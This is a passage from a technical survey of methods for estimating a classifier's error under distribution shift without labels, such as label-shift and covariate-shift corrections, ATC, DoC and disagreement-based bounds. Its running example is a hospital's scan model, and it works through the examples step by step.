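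If the source labels are evenly balanced and the model puts its boundary midway between the two curves, D₁ equals D₀ and both assumptions give the same error. Garg and colleagues write that the two errors differ for every classifier, but this claim results from a sign mistake in their derivation. The corollary still holds, because one classifier with two different errors is enough to show that no method can always be right.

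### What unlabelled data can rule out

The hospital can sometimes use unlabelled scans to show that label shift does not hold. Under label shift, 20% of healthy patients and 90% of ill patients would still show the sign, so the share of all scans showing it should lie between those figures. If 95% of the new scans showed the sign, the formula would put the share of ill patients at 107%. With 1,000 scans, that is too far outside the range to be chance, and the hospital could reject label shift. A program that limits its estimates to between 0 and 100% would hide this warning.

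A share inside the range does not confirm label shift. The earlier months with errors of 8% and 32% also had 760 signs, and both violate the assumption. Under label shift, this model's error must lie between 10% (everybody ill) and 20% (everybody healthy), so a label-shift estimate could not have matched the error in either month.

More detailed inputs allow a stricter check. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, explains that under label shift the target inputs are a mixture of the source distributions for each label. The only unknowns are the proportions, and the same proportions have to fit every input. Suppose radiologists grade the sign as clear, faint or absent. Among ill patients the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and among healthy patients they are 5%, 15% and 80%. If the new scans are 56% clear, 20% faint and 24% absent, each figure is possible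 on its own, but each requires a different proportion of ill patients: 93% for clear, 33% for faint and 80% for absent. Label shift is therefore false, because no single mixture fits all three.

Even if label shift fits the target inputs perfectly, covariate shift could still explain them. In Garg and colleagues' example, the target inputs are an exact mixture of the two curves under either assumption. Covariate shift is also harder than label shift to refute with unlabelled data, because it allows any distribution of inputs that the source data cover.

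Covariate shift implies about 650 ill patients and label shift implies 800, so information from outside the scans can help to choose between them. A regional count of cases or the hospital's own prescriptions might show which figure is closer, although neither source would rule out other kinds of concept shift.

### Cause and effect as a guide

Without such a count, a team usually has to choose an assumption based on what it knows about the cause of the change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues associate label shift with labels that cause the input, as do Lipton and colleagues, who give the example of a model whose only input is a cough. In normal times a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic the chance of pneumonia given a cough can rise a lot, so covariate shift would be a poor assumption. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) applies the same reasoning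 to image recognition, where objects cause the images.

Even when the label causes the input, how often it produces a given input may change. Suppose the hospital's extra patients do come from an outbreak, but publicity about it makes people seek help earlier, when only 80% of the ill show the sign. If 760 patients show the sign, then 93% of patients are ill, and the model's error is 20% instead of 12%.

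The hospital could look for this by asking when patients' symptoms began, which would provide evidence about the mechanism rather than test the scans. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) similarly notes that most of its own causal assumptions can't be tested without labelled target data, so background knowledge about which shifts are plausible is critical.

### Letting a few features change too

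The frequency of a disease and the mix of patients often change together, and neither covariate shift nor label shift on its own may then fit. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a weaker assumption called sparse joint shift. The label and up to m features may change together in any way, but the distribution of the other features, given the label and those m features, has to stay the same:

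P(other features | shifted features, Y) = Q(other features | shifted features, Y)

With m = 0, this assumption is label shift. It also includes covariate shift when only a few features drive the change. If all the features may shift, it allows any shift.

Chen and colleagues prove that the target inputs then determine the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and so the model's error, if the remaining features distinguish the labels well enough. The distributions of those features for the different labels must be linearly independent, meaning that no weighted combination of some of them reproduces another. This must hold for every possible choice of m features, because nobody knows in advance which features have shifted. At least one feature must therefore be left over after setting aside the features that shifted and any others that could be mistaken for them, so m must be less than half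 the total number of features. A hospital that records only the sign and the patient's sex has two features, so it cannot meet this condition even for m = 1.

SEES searches for weights that make the source inputs match the target inputs. The weights can depend only on the label and at most m features. SEES then applies them to the model's old results. The chosen features also serve as an explanation of the shift.

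In the main case study, a model predicts whether a person will test positive for COVID-19. Chen and colleagues started with a 40% positive rate among both younger and older people, then raised it to 50% among younger people and 80% among older people. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES identified age as the shifted feature and estimated a change of 16.7 points. BBSE, which assumes label shift, estimated 26.3 points, and KLIEP, which assumes covariate shift, estimated 1.6. The simulated shift exactly satisfies SEES's assumption of sparse joint shift and violates the assumptions of the other two methods, so SEES should give the most accurate estimate here.

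Chen and colleagues made a more informative comparison using real shifts. They trained models on data from one state or year and estimated their accuracy on another. The table gives the typical error of these estimates (root mean square error, in percentage points) for two versions of SEES.

| Dataset | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by state | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
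| Income, by state | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, by year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The continuous version of SEES did best on all three datasets, but the discrete version, which has the mathematical guarantee, did slightly worse than BBSE on the insurance dataset. Although SEES is more flexible, BBSE was slightly better when only the label frequencies changed, and SEES's errors tended to grow as more features shifted.

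### Different changes in different groups

A team that knows which features matter can avoid the search. Suppose the sign appears in 95% of ill women, 70% of ill men and 20% of healthy people of either sex. In a new month, the disease becomes less common among women and more common among men.

| | Old: sign present | Old: ill | New: sign present | New: ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 women | 420 | 400 | 345 | 300 |
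| 400 men | 130 | 100 | 205 | 250 |
| Total | 550 | 500 | 550 | 550 |

The sign appears in 550 of 1,000 scans both times, so a label-shift calculation on the totals shows no change and still gives an error of 15%. But the model now misses 15 ill women and 75 ill men and raises 90 false alarms, so the true error is 18%. Separate calculations for women and men give the correct number of ill patients of each sex from the scans alone.

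*A generalized approach to label shift* calls this situation conditional probability shift. A team chooses some features z, such as age or sex, and allows P(Y|z) to change, while the distribution of the other features x given z and the label stays the same. The paper proves that the new chance of each label is then proportional to the old chance times a correction:

Q(y | x, z) ∝ P(y | x, z) × Q(y | z) / P(y | z)

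In the example, the share of men who are ill has risen to 2.5 times what it was, and the share who are healthy has halved. The chance that a man with the sign is ill therefore rises from 54% to 85%. The only unknown is Q(y | z), which the paper models with a regression and estimates by EM. Each round fits the target inputs at least as well as the last, but EM may converge to a solution that isn't the best one.

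The paper tests the method on MIMIC, a database of intensive-care patients, by resampling the records to change how common a disease is among older patients. In one test, chronic lung disease affected 10% of both age groups in the source data, but 80% of the older group in the target data. The corrected classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on ill and healthy patients) of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for SEES, 0.62 and 0.64 for two label-shift methods, and 0.52 for an uncorrected classifier. When the disease rate in the source data was 20%, SEES was slightly ahead of the corrected classifier, at 0.86 against 0.85. These figures measure how well a corrected classifier predicts, not how closely the method estimates the error of the model already in use. The paper leaves open how to choose z from the data and whether the method tolerates small violations of its assumption.

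Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, use the same assumption for demographic groups, and their formula gives the error of an existing model directly. Within each group, the frequency of the label may change, but the distribution of inputs given the label may not. The model's miss rate and false-alarm rate in each group therefore stay as they were, and

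target error = sum over groups of (group's share) × [π × miss rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

where π is the new share of ill people in that group. For the hospital this is 0.6 × 0.125 + 0.4 × 0.2625, or 18%. The formula requires the hospital to record each patient's group and the model to do better than chance within every group. Smaller groups also make the estimates less precise. With 400 men and a gap of only 50 points between the ill and the healthy, the estimated share of ill men is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

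Asiaee and Aryan's experiments concern fairness more than error estimation. In simulated data, the difference between two groups' error rates stayed at about 0.03 however much the label frequencies shifted, while the difference between their rates of positive predictions rose from near zero to over 0.2. Both results match their theory. Asiaee and Aryan built the shifts to satisfy their assumption, so the experiments can't show how often it holds in practice.

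### When patients and data faults change together

All these assumptions describe changes in the cases themselves, but the recorded data can also change when the cases do not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* separates the actual features X from the recorded features X*. In its example, a music service uses subscribers' recent listening to predict who will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because the software fails to match subscribers with their activity and records zero for people who are still listening.

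The paper compares two estimators that make opposite assumptions about such a drop. Importance weighting treats the drop as the result of a change in the population. Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones and gives them the old labels, as if only the recorded values had changed. The table gives each estimator's average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

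| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption is correct, but if the assumption is wrong, the method does worse than assuming no change. When both things change, neither method is reliable.

The proposed solution uses records the software already keeps, such as whether a database lookup succeeded or how old a stored value is. An engineer reproduces the observed fault in the old labelled data and reweights those data to match the new population on features the fault did not affect. The engineer then runs the model on the reweighted data and counts its mistakes.

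Suppose 76% of the hospital's new patients have the sign and covariate shift holds, but a fault makes the software record "no sign" for a random fifth of all scans. The monitor then receives 608 signs, and ordinary importance weighting estimates an error of 15.4%. If the software logs which scans failed, the hospital can use the other scans to find that the true share is 76%. It can then reweight the old records to that share and erase a random fifth of their signs to reproduce the fault. On these records, the model raises about 111 false alarms and misses about 151 ill patients, giving a correct error estimate of 26.2%. The hospital can also see that repairing the fault would reduce the error to 16.5%.

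The paper tests this approach on 12 benchmark datasets and three prediction problems that unfold over time, with faults that the researchers added. Accounting for both kinds of change generally, but not always, gave the best estimates. For subscribers with missing data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming no change. The main tests assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates improved as engineers identified more of them.

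The method still assumes that, among subscribers who match on the features used for weighting, the other features and the outcomes follow the same pattern as before. In a 12-week illustration with the music service, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The added faults did not cause the fall, and the researchers did not establish why it happened.

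## Accuracy estimators whose assumptions are not stated

Importance weighting and label-shift correction both derive an accuracy estimate from an assumption about what has changed. Other estimators apply a simple rule to the model's confidence scores. The main argument for such a rule is that its estimates have come close to the true accuracy on many benchmark datasets. These estimators are easy to run and often accurate, but users have little way of knowing in advance which changes will make them fail.

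### Average Thresholded Confidence

The best known of them is Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in the same 2022 paper that proved no estimator can work for every kind of shift. It has four steps:

1. Score each source case held back from training. The score can be the model's confidence in its prediction or the negative entropy, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on one label.
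2. Count the model's mistakes on these cases to get the source error.
3. Choose a threshold t so that the share of source cases scoring below t equals the source error.
4. Report the share of target cases scoring below t as the target error.

The hospital's one-sign model has only two confidence levels, 82% and 89%, so no threshold puts 15% of the old cases below it. Suppose the hospital switches to a model that reads the whole image and gives each patient a separate score. The table lists ten old and ten new patients, each group ordered by confidence.

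| Old patients: confidence | Old patients: prediction | New patients: confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | right | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | right | 0.91 |
| 0.92 | right | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | wrong | 0.83 |
| 0.86 | right | 0.77 |
| 0.81 | right | 0.69 |
| 0.74 | right | 0.64 |
| 0.66 | wrong | 0.60 |
| 0.58 | right | 0.55 |

The model got two of the ten old patients wrong, so the source error is 20%. ATC uses a threshold of 0.70 because two old patients fall below it, which matches that error. Four new patients fall below 0.70, so ATC estimates an error of 40%. Average confidence, which requires calibration on the target data, would give 22% for the same patients.

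The model got only one of the two old patients below the threshold wrong. It was right about the other, at 0.58, and made its second mistake on a patient above the threshold, at 0.90. ATC requires only that the number of old patients below the threshold equal the number the model got wrong, so it doesn't identify individual mistakes.

### When the threshold gives the right answer

The share of target cases below the threshold must equal the target error. Both can be split into two parts:

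share below t = (wrong and below t) + (right and below t)

target error = (wrong and below t) + (wrong and above t)

The first part is the same in both lines, so ATC's estimate is correct exactly when the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right answers below it. Among the old patients there is one of each, because the threshold was chosen in step 3 to make these numbers equal. These numbers may differ among the new patients. If the model is wrong about all four new patients below 0.70 and right about the other six, the error is 40%, as estimated. If it is also wrong about three of those six, the error is 70%, but the scores and the estimate are the same.

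In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the requirement more loosely, as a stable relation between scores and errors from validation to deployment. If the disease were defined more narrowly, that relation would change but the scores would not, so ATC would still give the old error estimate.

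Garg and colleagues analyse an artificial problem in which the balance still holds after a shift. Each case has a genuine signal and a shortcut, a feature that usually indicates the right label but doesn't determine it. Suppose, for example, that the signal's strength is spread evenly between 1 and 9. The model adds 3 to that strength when the shortcut indicates the right label and subtracts 3 when it indicates the wrong one. The model is right if the total is above zero, and its confidence grows with the total's distance from zero.

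When the shortcut helps, every total is at least 4, so the model is always right and confident. When the shortcut misleads, the model is wrong about signals between 1 and 3, which are a quarter of these cases. ATC sets its threshold at a distance of 1 from zero, so it counts signals between 2 and 4 as errors, which are also a quarter. The share counted as errors equals the true error rate in both groups, so ATC's accuracy estimate stays correct however often the shortcut misleads.

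Garg and colleagues also show that a narrower range of signals can bias the estimate. If signal strengths now run only from 1 to 3.5, the model is wrong about 80% of the cases with a misleading shortcut, but only 60% of those cases fall below the threshold, so ATC's estimate of the error is too low. This is covariate shift with full overlap, because each input keeps its label and every new input could have occurred before. Importance weighting with the correct weights would therefore give the right error. The assumptions behind importance weighting are not enough for ATC, whose accuracy depends on how a particular model distributes its confidence.

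### The original tests

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on four broad kinds of shift. They used images with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, re-collected versions of well-known image datasets, and data from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts that includes satellite images and product reviews. They also used BREEDS, where the classes stay the same but the target data contain subgroups the model has never seen, such as new breeds of a familiar animal.

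ATC was more than twice as accurate as the next best method on CIFAR, a set of small images, and three to four times as accurate on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. On most datasets outside BREEDS, its average error was between about 1 and 5 percentage points. Its advantage was smaller on some datasets, such as microscope images of cells, where ATC was off by 4.5 points and average confidence by 4.8.

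Accuracy was much harder to estimate on new subgroups. On the four BREEDS datasets, the entropy version of ATC was off by 7 to 18 points on average. It still did better than the other methods, but an 18-point error would be too large for most decisions about whether to keep a model running.

These results were mainly for images. In the later census tests by Białek and colleagues, ATC did little or no better than assuming that nothing had changed.

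### Using earlier shifts to predict the next one

Difference of confidences (DoC) is a simpler rule that treats a drop in average confidence as an equal drop in accuracy:

estimated target error = source error + (average source confidence − average target confidence)

For the ten patients, average confidence falls from 83.8% to 77.9%, so DoC adds 5.9 points to the old error rate of 20% and estimates a new error rate of about 26%. Subtracting the old average cancels any constant overconfidence, such as when the model was 4 points too confident before and still is now. But if accuracy falls by 2 points for every point of confidence, DoC captures only half of the loss.

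A team with labels from several earlier shifts can learn that ratio. For each labelled dataset, it records the model's accuracy and a statistic of the shift, such as the drop in average confidence or a distance between internal features. It then fits a regression that predicts accuracy from the statistic and applies it to new unlabelled data. Suppose the error rose by twice the drop in confidence after each of three earlier scanner changes. The fitted line would then predict an error of about 32% from the 5.9-point drop. The same ten scores have now produced four estimates of the error: 22%, 26%, 32% and 40%.

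The regression assumes that the next shift will follow the same line as the earlier ones. Garg and colleagues tested this on Living-17, one of the BREEDS datasets. They fitted a regression for DoC on labelled shifts with familiar subgroups, then applied it to shifts with new subgroups. This reduced DoC's average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, so the earlier shifts were somewhat informative. But the relation between confidence and accuracy was clearly different for the new subgroups, and ATC, which used no labelled shifts, had an average error of 10.2 points.

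A team without labelled data from real shifts can simulate shifts before release, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* mentions. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) prepared DoC for label shift by drawing 100 validation samples with different label frequencies and training its regression on them. On ten tabular datasets with four classifiers each, DoC came a close second to LEAP, a method designed for label shift, and clearly outperformed ATC.

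Moreo generated the test samples in the same way as the regression samples, and acknowledges that this may have given DoC an advantage. The result shows that DoC works well when someone has correctly guessed the kind of shift in advance. The experiment did not test what happens when the guess is wrong, as when a hospital simulates a change in disease frequency and then gets a faulty scanner.

### Meta-learned evaluators

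*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends regression to many models at once. Its system, MetaEvaluator, is a small neural network. The inputs are three distances between a model's internal outputs on its training data and on the target data, and a context vector, which is a short list of numbers that represents the model being evaluated.

Training alternates between two steps. The system first adjusts each reference model's context vector to predict that model's known accuracy on a range of shifted datasets. It then adjusts the shared network so that these predictions also work on other shifted datasets. This is meta-learning, because the network learns how to adapt to new models. When a new model arrives, the system runs it on some of the labelled datasets and fits a context vector in a few steps, without changing the shared network. It can then estimate the model's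 accuracy on unlabelled data.

Pham and colleagues built a synthetic collection of about 2.5 million images and 3.4 million questions paired with database queries. For image classifiers outside the reference group, MetaEvaluator's accuracy estimates were off by 3.8 points on average, compared with 16.6 for DoC and 17.5 for ATC. For models that turn questions into database queries, its estimates were off by 3.7 points. Averaging a model's accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets gave errors of about 10 points in both settings, so MetaEvaluator learned more than how to find similar datasets.

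MetaEvaluator still assumes that new shifts resemble those in its training collection. Pham and colleagues drew the data for both training steps from that collection, and their plots show that it largely overlaps with established benchmarks. They created the image shifts by changing features such as lighting, background and camera angle, then removed images whose content no longer matched the label. This filtering is sensible for building a clean dataset, but it deliberately excludes concept shift. MetaEvaluator was therefore not trained on cases such as a month in which the images look normal but the correct diagnoses have changed.

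### Larger errors, larger overestimates

An estimator's average error may not show whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate accuracy. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) compared four confidence-based estimators on 11 image datasets with many shifts and training methods. Garg had also led the work on ATC. The table gives their results for models trained without domain-adversarial methods, which try to make source and target features similar. The fourth estimator, confidence optimal transport (COT), measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the old label frequencies.

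| Estimator | Average miss (points) | Shifts where the true error was no higher than estimated | Average miss when accuracy was overstated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |

An estimator equally likely to miss in either direction would have about 50% in the middle column. ATC overstated accuracy for 70% of the shifts, by an average of 8.4 points. For the other 30%, its average miss was under 3 points. These figures imply that ATC's estimates were about 5 points too high on average, although Rosenfeld and Garg describe such estimates as accurate on average. With domain-adversarial training, ATC overstated accuracy for 82% of shifts.

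The overstatement also grew as the true error rose. One likely reason is that a model's confidence falls on unfamiliar data, but less than its accuracy does. Suppose an estimator detects 60% of any increase from the hospital's original error of 15%. If the true error rises to 20%, the estimate is 18%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true error rises to 55%, the estimate is 39%, 16 points too low. The logistic regression in Kivimäki and colleagues' circular example is an extreme case.

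In the second case, a hospital with an error limit of 40% would keep using the model. The estimator is therefore least reliable in the months when the hospital most needs to stop using the model.

Zang and colleagues also report that confidence-based estimators tend to overstate the performance of radar detectors when background echoes change, and Pham and colleagues found that ATC and DoC systematically overstated performance. Zang and colleagues propose comparing a detector's output probabilities with the label frequencies in its training data, which gave better estimates on measured radar data. But this method assumes, without stating it, that targets stay as common as they were in training. If they become more common, even a perfect detector's outputs will move away from the old frequencies, and the change will look like a loss of performance.

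Rosenfeld and Garg tried to correct the bias by making every estimate more pessimistic. For each dataset, they learned the correction from all the others, aiming for a chosen share of estimates that did not overstate accuracy, and then tested it on the dataset they had left out. The actual share came fairly close to the target but did not reach it. The corrected estimates also missed by more on average than Rosenfeld and Garg's own error bound, which uses disagreement between models.

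### The unnamed condition

Rosenfeld and Garg use these results to support a more general argument. Nobody can bound the error under a shift without an assumption, so if an estimator has worked in many experiments, some condition must have held in them. Using the estimator on a new shift means assuming that this condition will hold again. But since the method's developers have not said what it is, users can't judge whether their own case satisfies it.

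They add that deciding when to trust a black box that has always been right is an old philosophical problem, which they link to David Hume's question of why the past should guide the future. They set it aside because these estimators have sometimes been wrong.

A stated assumption about the world, such as covariate shift, lets people use what they know, even though the hospital can't verify it from unlabelled scans either. A doctor may know that the guideline has changed, and an engineer may know that the new scanner handles some tissue differently. ATC also has a condition, which is that the number of confident mistakes must equal the number of hesitant right answers. But neither the doctor nor the engineer is likely to know how many confident mistakes the model is making this month, and they would have little need for ATC if they did.

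### The case for using them

The practical case for ATC is stronger. Importance weighting needs a weight for every kind of input and quickly loses precision as more features shift, which is a serious problem for images with thousands of pixels. ATC avoids this by reducing each image to one score, and it needs no second model or retraining. For many image models, the realistic alternative is to assume that accuracy hasn't changed, which can be a much worse guess.

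*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the broadest evidence, covering 6,572 test settings across six tasks. The tasks included outlining the prostate, parts of the heart and stroke lesions on scans, many of which came from scanners or hospitals not represented in the training data. The paper's tool, MOVAL, fits a separate threshold or calibration setting for each predicted class, because a model trained mostly on common classes tends to be overconfident about those and underconfident about rare ones. In three classification tasks, separate thresholds reduced ATC's average estimation error from 4.4 points to 3.5, and a combination of several estimators had an error of 3.1.

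Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues call it "an assumption, not a guarantee" that settings fitted on old data will suit new data. They designed MOVAL for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner or protocol, and they ask users to ensure that the meaning of the labels and the patient population stay the same. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking the estimates against a small labelled sample. When they tested on only the two rarest classes of a ten-class dataset, the estimates were off by an average of 27 points with the original methods and still about 22 with separate settings for each class.

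### What benchmark results can support

Rankings from one benchmark do not always carry over to the next. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared nine existing estimators, counting variants, on 18 combinations of dataset and shift. ATC's estimates were off by 8.5 percentage points on average and DoC's by 12.7, so ATC was more accurate, as in 2022. The ranking looks less stable on individual datasets. The table compares average errors from the two papers, in percentage points, using the entropy version of ATC.

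| Dataset | DoC, 2022 | ATC, 2022 | DoC, 2026 | ATC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 14.6 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 6.1 | 2.9 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| ImageNet, natural shift | 5.8 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| Satellite images | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

On handwritten digits, the ranking reversed completely. The 2026 paper used a different kind of network for the digits and included models saved at different stages of training. Either change could have affected the ranking, because ATC depends on how a model distributes its confidence. Good estimates from ATC on one model are therefore weak evidence that it will work well on another, even on the same dataset.

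Li, Zhao and colleagues propose an estimator, FRAP, which combines the deployed model's predictions with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions. It then applies a threshold, as ATC does. FRAP had the lowest average miss, 6.5 points, just ahead of 6.7 for a thresholded version of COT. When the researchers replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones as a stress test, FRAP's average miss rose only to 8.1, still slightly below ATC's. Small differences in a benchmark average are evidently weak evidence that an estimator works for the reason its designers give.

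Moreo's comparison also found that no method was best for every kind of shift. In the covariate-shift tests, language models trained on one set of reviews, such as film reviews, were tested on mixtures with a growing share of reviews from another, such as reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and datasets, the accuracy estimates from ATC and DoC were off by about 4 points, compared with 5 for assuming that accuracy had not changed. None of the methods could fully compensate for the shift when most of the reviews came from the new source.

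Useful evidence for the hospital would come from tests on its own model, or a similarly trained one, under the kind of change it expects. If it plans to buy a scanner, it should look for tests on scanners whose data was not used to choose or tune the estimator. The results should include some large losses of accuracy and show the estimator's largest errors as well as its average error. The brain-scan tests of MOVAL come close to this, because the researchers trained on one scanner and tested on 12 others.

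A large number of tests is less informative if most of them involve the same kind of shift. Of the 197 shifts in MOVAL's classification tests, 190 were artificial corruptions of two standard image datasets, and seven were collections of skin images from other institutions. A blurred photograph of a dog still has the label "dog", so more corruptions cannot show how accurate an estimator is when the labels change. Even thousands of such tests would give a hospital about to adopt a new disease definition no evidence that the estimate will be right.

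## Disagreement between models as a sign of error

If two models give different answers for the same patient, at least one of them is wrong. A hospital can therefore train a second model on its old records, run both models on the new scans and count how often their predictions differ, without labelling the new scans. Suppose the models differed for 10% of the old patients and now differ for 30%. Their error rates on the new patients must add up to at least 30%, so at least one model is wrong for at least 15% of them.

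Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may be wrong. With two possible labels,

disagreement = error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × share of cases that both get wrong

The hospital can calculate the left-hand side from unlabelled data, but it needs an assumption about the right-hand side to work out its own model's error.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

One possible assumption is that the models make their mistakes independently. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, used the covariance of several classifiers' predictions to recover the accuracy of each. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Take three models, each as accurate on ill patients as on healthy ones, and let a be twice a model's accuracy minus 1. For models 1 and 2,

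2 × agreement − 1 = a₁ × a₂

and the other two pairs give similar equations. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of patients, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then a₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and the first model is 90% accurate. The others come out at 80% and 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit the same data, so the method also has to assume that the models do better than chance.

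Models trained on the same records usually make mistakes on the same cases, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, added logical constraints. For example, if one classifier labels an animal a cat and another labels it a dog, at least one of them must be wrong. The resulting accuracy estimates were within a few percent of the true values on four real datasets.

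*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) builds on a 2020 observation by Nakkiran and Bansal that two neural networks trained on the same data with different random seeds disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. The paper proves that the two rates are equal on average if the networks are calibrated as a group. Suppose 80% of the networks predict disease for certain patients, and 80% of those patients are ill. A randomly chosen network is then wrong about them 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), and two randomly chosen networks disagree equally often.

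In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that this is circular, because checking whether the group is calibrated on the new data requires the missing labels. They also found that calibration gets worse as disagreement increases, even on familiar data, so the equality is least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when a monitor most needs it. In the 2026 benchmark by Li, Zhao and colleagues, estimates based on this equality were off by 14.9 points on average, the worst of the nine existing estimators.

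Calibration is sufficient but not necessary for the disagreement rate to match the error rate. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example in which two models each get two of four cases wrong and share one mistake. They disagree on two cases, so their disagreement rate matches the first model's error rate even though the second model is badly calibrated. By the formula above, this match occurs whenever the first model shares exactly half of the second model's mistakes, which cannot be checked with unlabelled data.

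In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied hundreds of neural networks across more than 20 benchmarks. On many shifts, plotting the networks' source accuracy against their target accuracy gives nearly a straight line once both axes are rescaled. Plotting source agreement against target agreement for pairs of networks gives nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a team can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. On satellite images, the two lines had slopes of 0.952 and 0.954. Where the pattern held, the estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average.

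The pattern failed on tissue images from different hospitals and on wildlife photographs, but the agreement points there were visibly scattered, so a team would have had some warning. The matching slopes appeared only for neural networks. Most of the lines came from at least 150 separately trained models, far more than a hospital would normally have.

Disagreement between networks would not reveal a change in the labels alone. If the scans look the same, every pair of networks agrees as often as before, so all the points fall on the diagonal. The fit looks perfect, and the estimate equals the old accuracy.

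### A bound from the strongest critic

Rosenfeld and Garg use disagreement to calculate an upper limit on the error. They call their method DIS². For two classifiers f and g, the disagreement discrepancy is how much more often they disagree on target inputs than on source inputs:

Δ(f, g) = disagreement on target inputs − disagreement on source inputs

Now treat the true labels as the output of another classifier, y*. The model's error is how often it disagrees with y*, so by definition

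target error = source error + Δ(f, y*)

The hospital can't calculate the last term, because it doesn't know y* for the new patients. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic, a classifier trained to agree with the model on source inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, then

target error ≤ source error + Δ(f, critic)

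The reasoning is that the critic is trained to make this model look bad, whereas the true labels are not chosen for that purpose.

In the month with 760 signs, a critic that always predicts "healthy" disagrees with the hospital's model whenever the sign is present. The sign is present in 55% of old patients and 76% of new ones, so the discrepancy is 21 points. No other rule based on the sign gives a larger discrepancy, so the bound is 15% + 21%, or 36%. Under covariate shift the true error is 16.5%, so the bound is correct but loose.

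The bound also needs an allowance for sampling error. With n_S source cases, n_T target cases and an accepted failure probability δ, it is

√[(n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T)]

For 1,000 patients in each group and δ = 1%, this adds 10.7 points and raises the bound to about 47%.

If the critic can be any function, the bound is always valid under covariate shift but usually useless. With detailed images, such a critic could agree with the model on every old scan and disagree on every new one, making the bound 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear classifiers built on the model's internal features or on its logits (the raw score it gives each class). They assume that the trained critic still has at least as large a discrepancy as the true labels. Earlier research supports this assumption by suggesting that a simple classifier on a network's features can often be accurate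 on shifted data.

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. It therefore can't be independent evidence that the bound holds. Its advantage over ATC's unstated condition is that people can sometimes predict when the assumption will fail.

The table gives results for the same 11 image datasets on which ATC's error estimates were at least as high as the true error for only 30% of shifts. The last two columns cover models trained to make source and target features similar.

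| Version of DIS² | Bound held | Average miss (points) | Bound held, matched features | Average miss, matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on all features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling allowance | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |

An upper bound on error that is 15 points too high on average can still reassure a hospital whose model's error is far below the hospital's limit. But if that limit is 20%, the bound will often exceed it even when the model is fine. This is partly because some of the shifts had only 68 target images, for which the allowance for sample size alone is at least 18 points.

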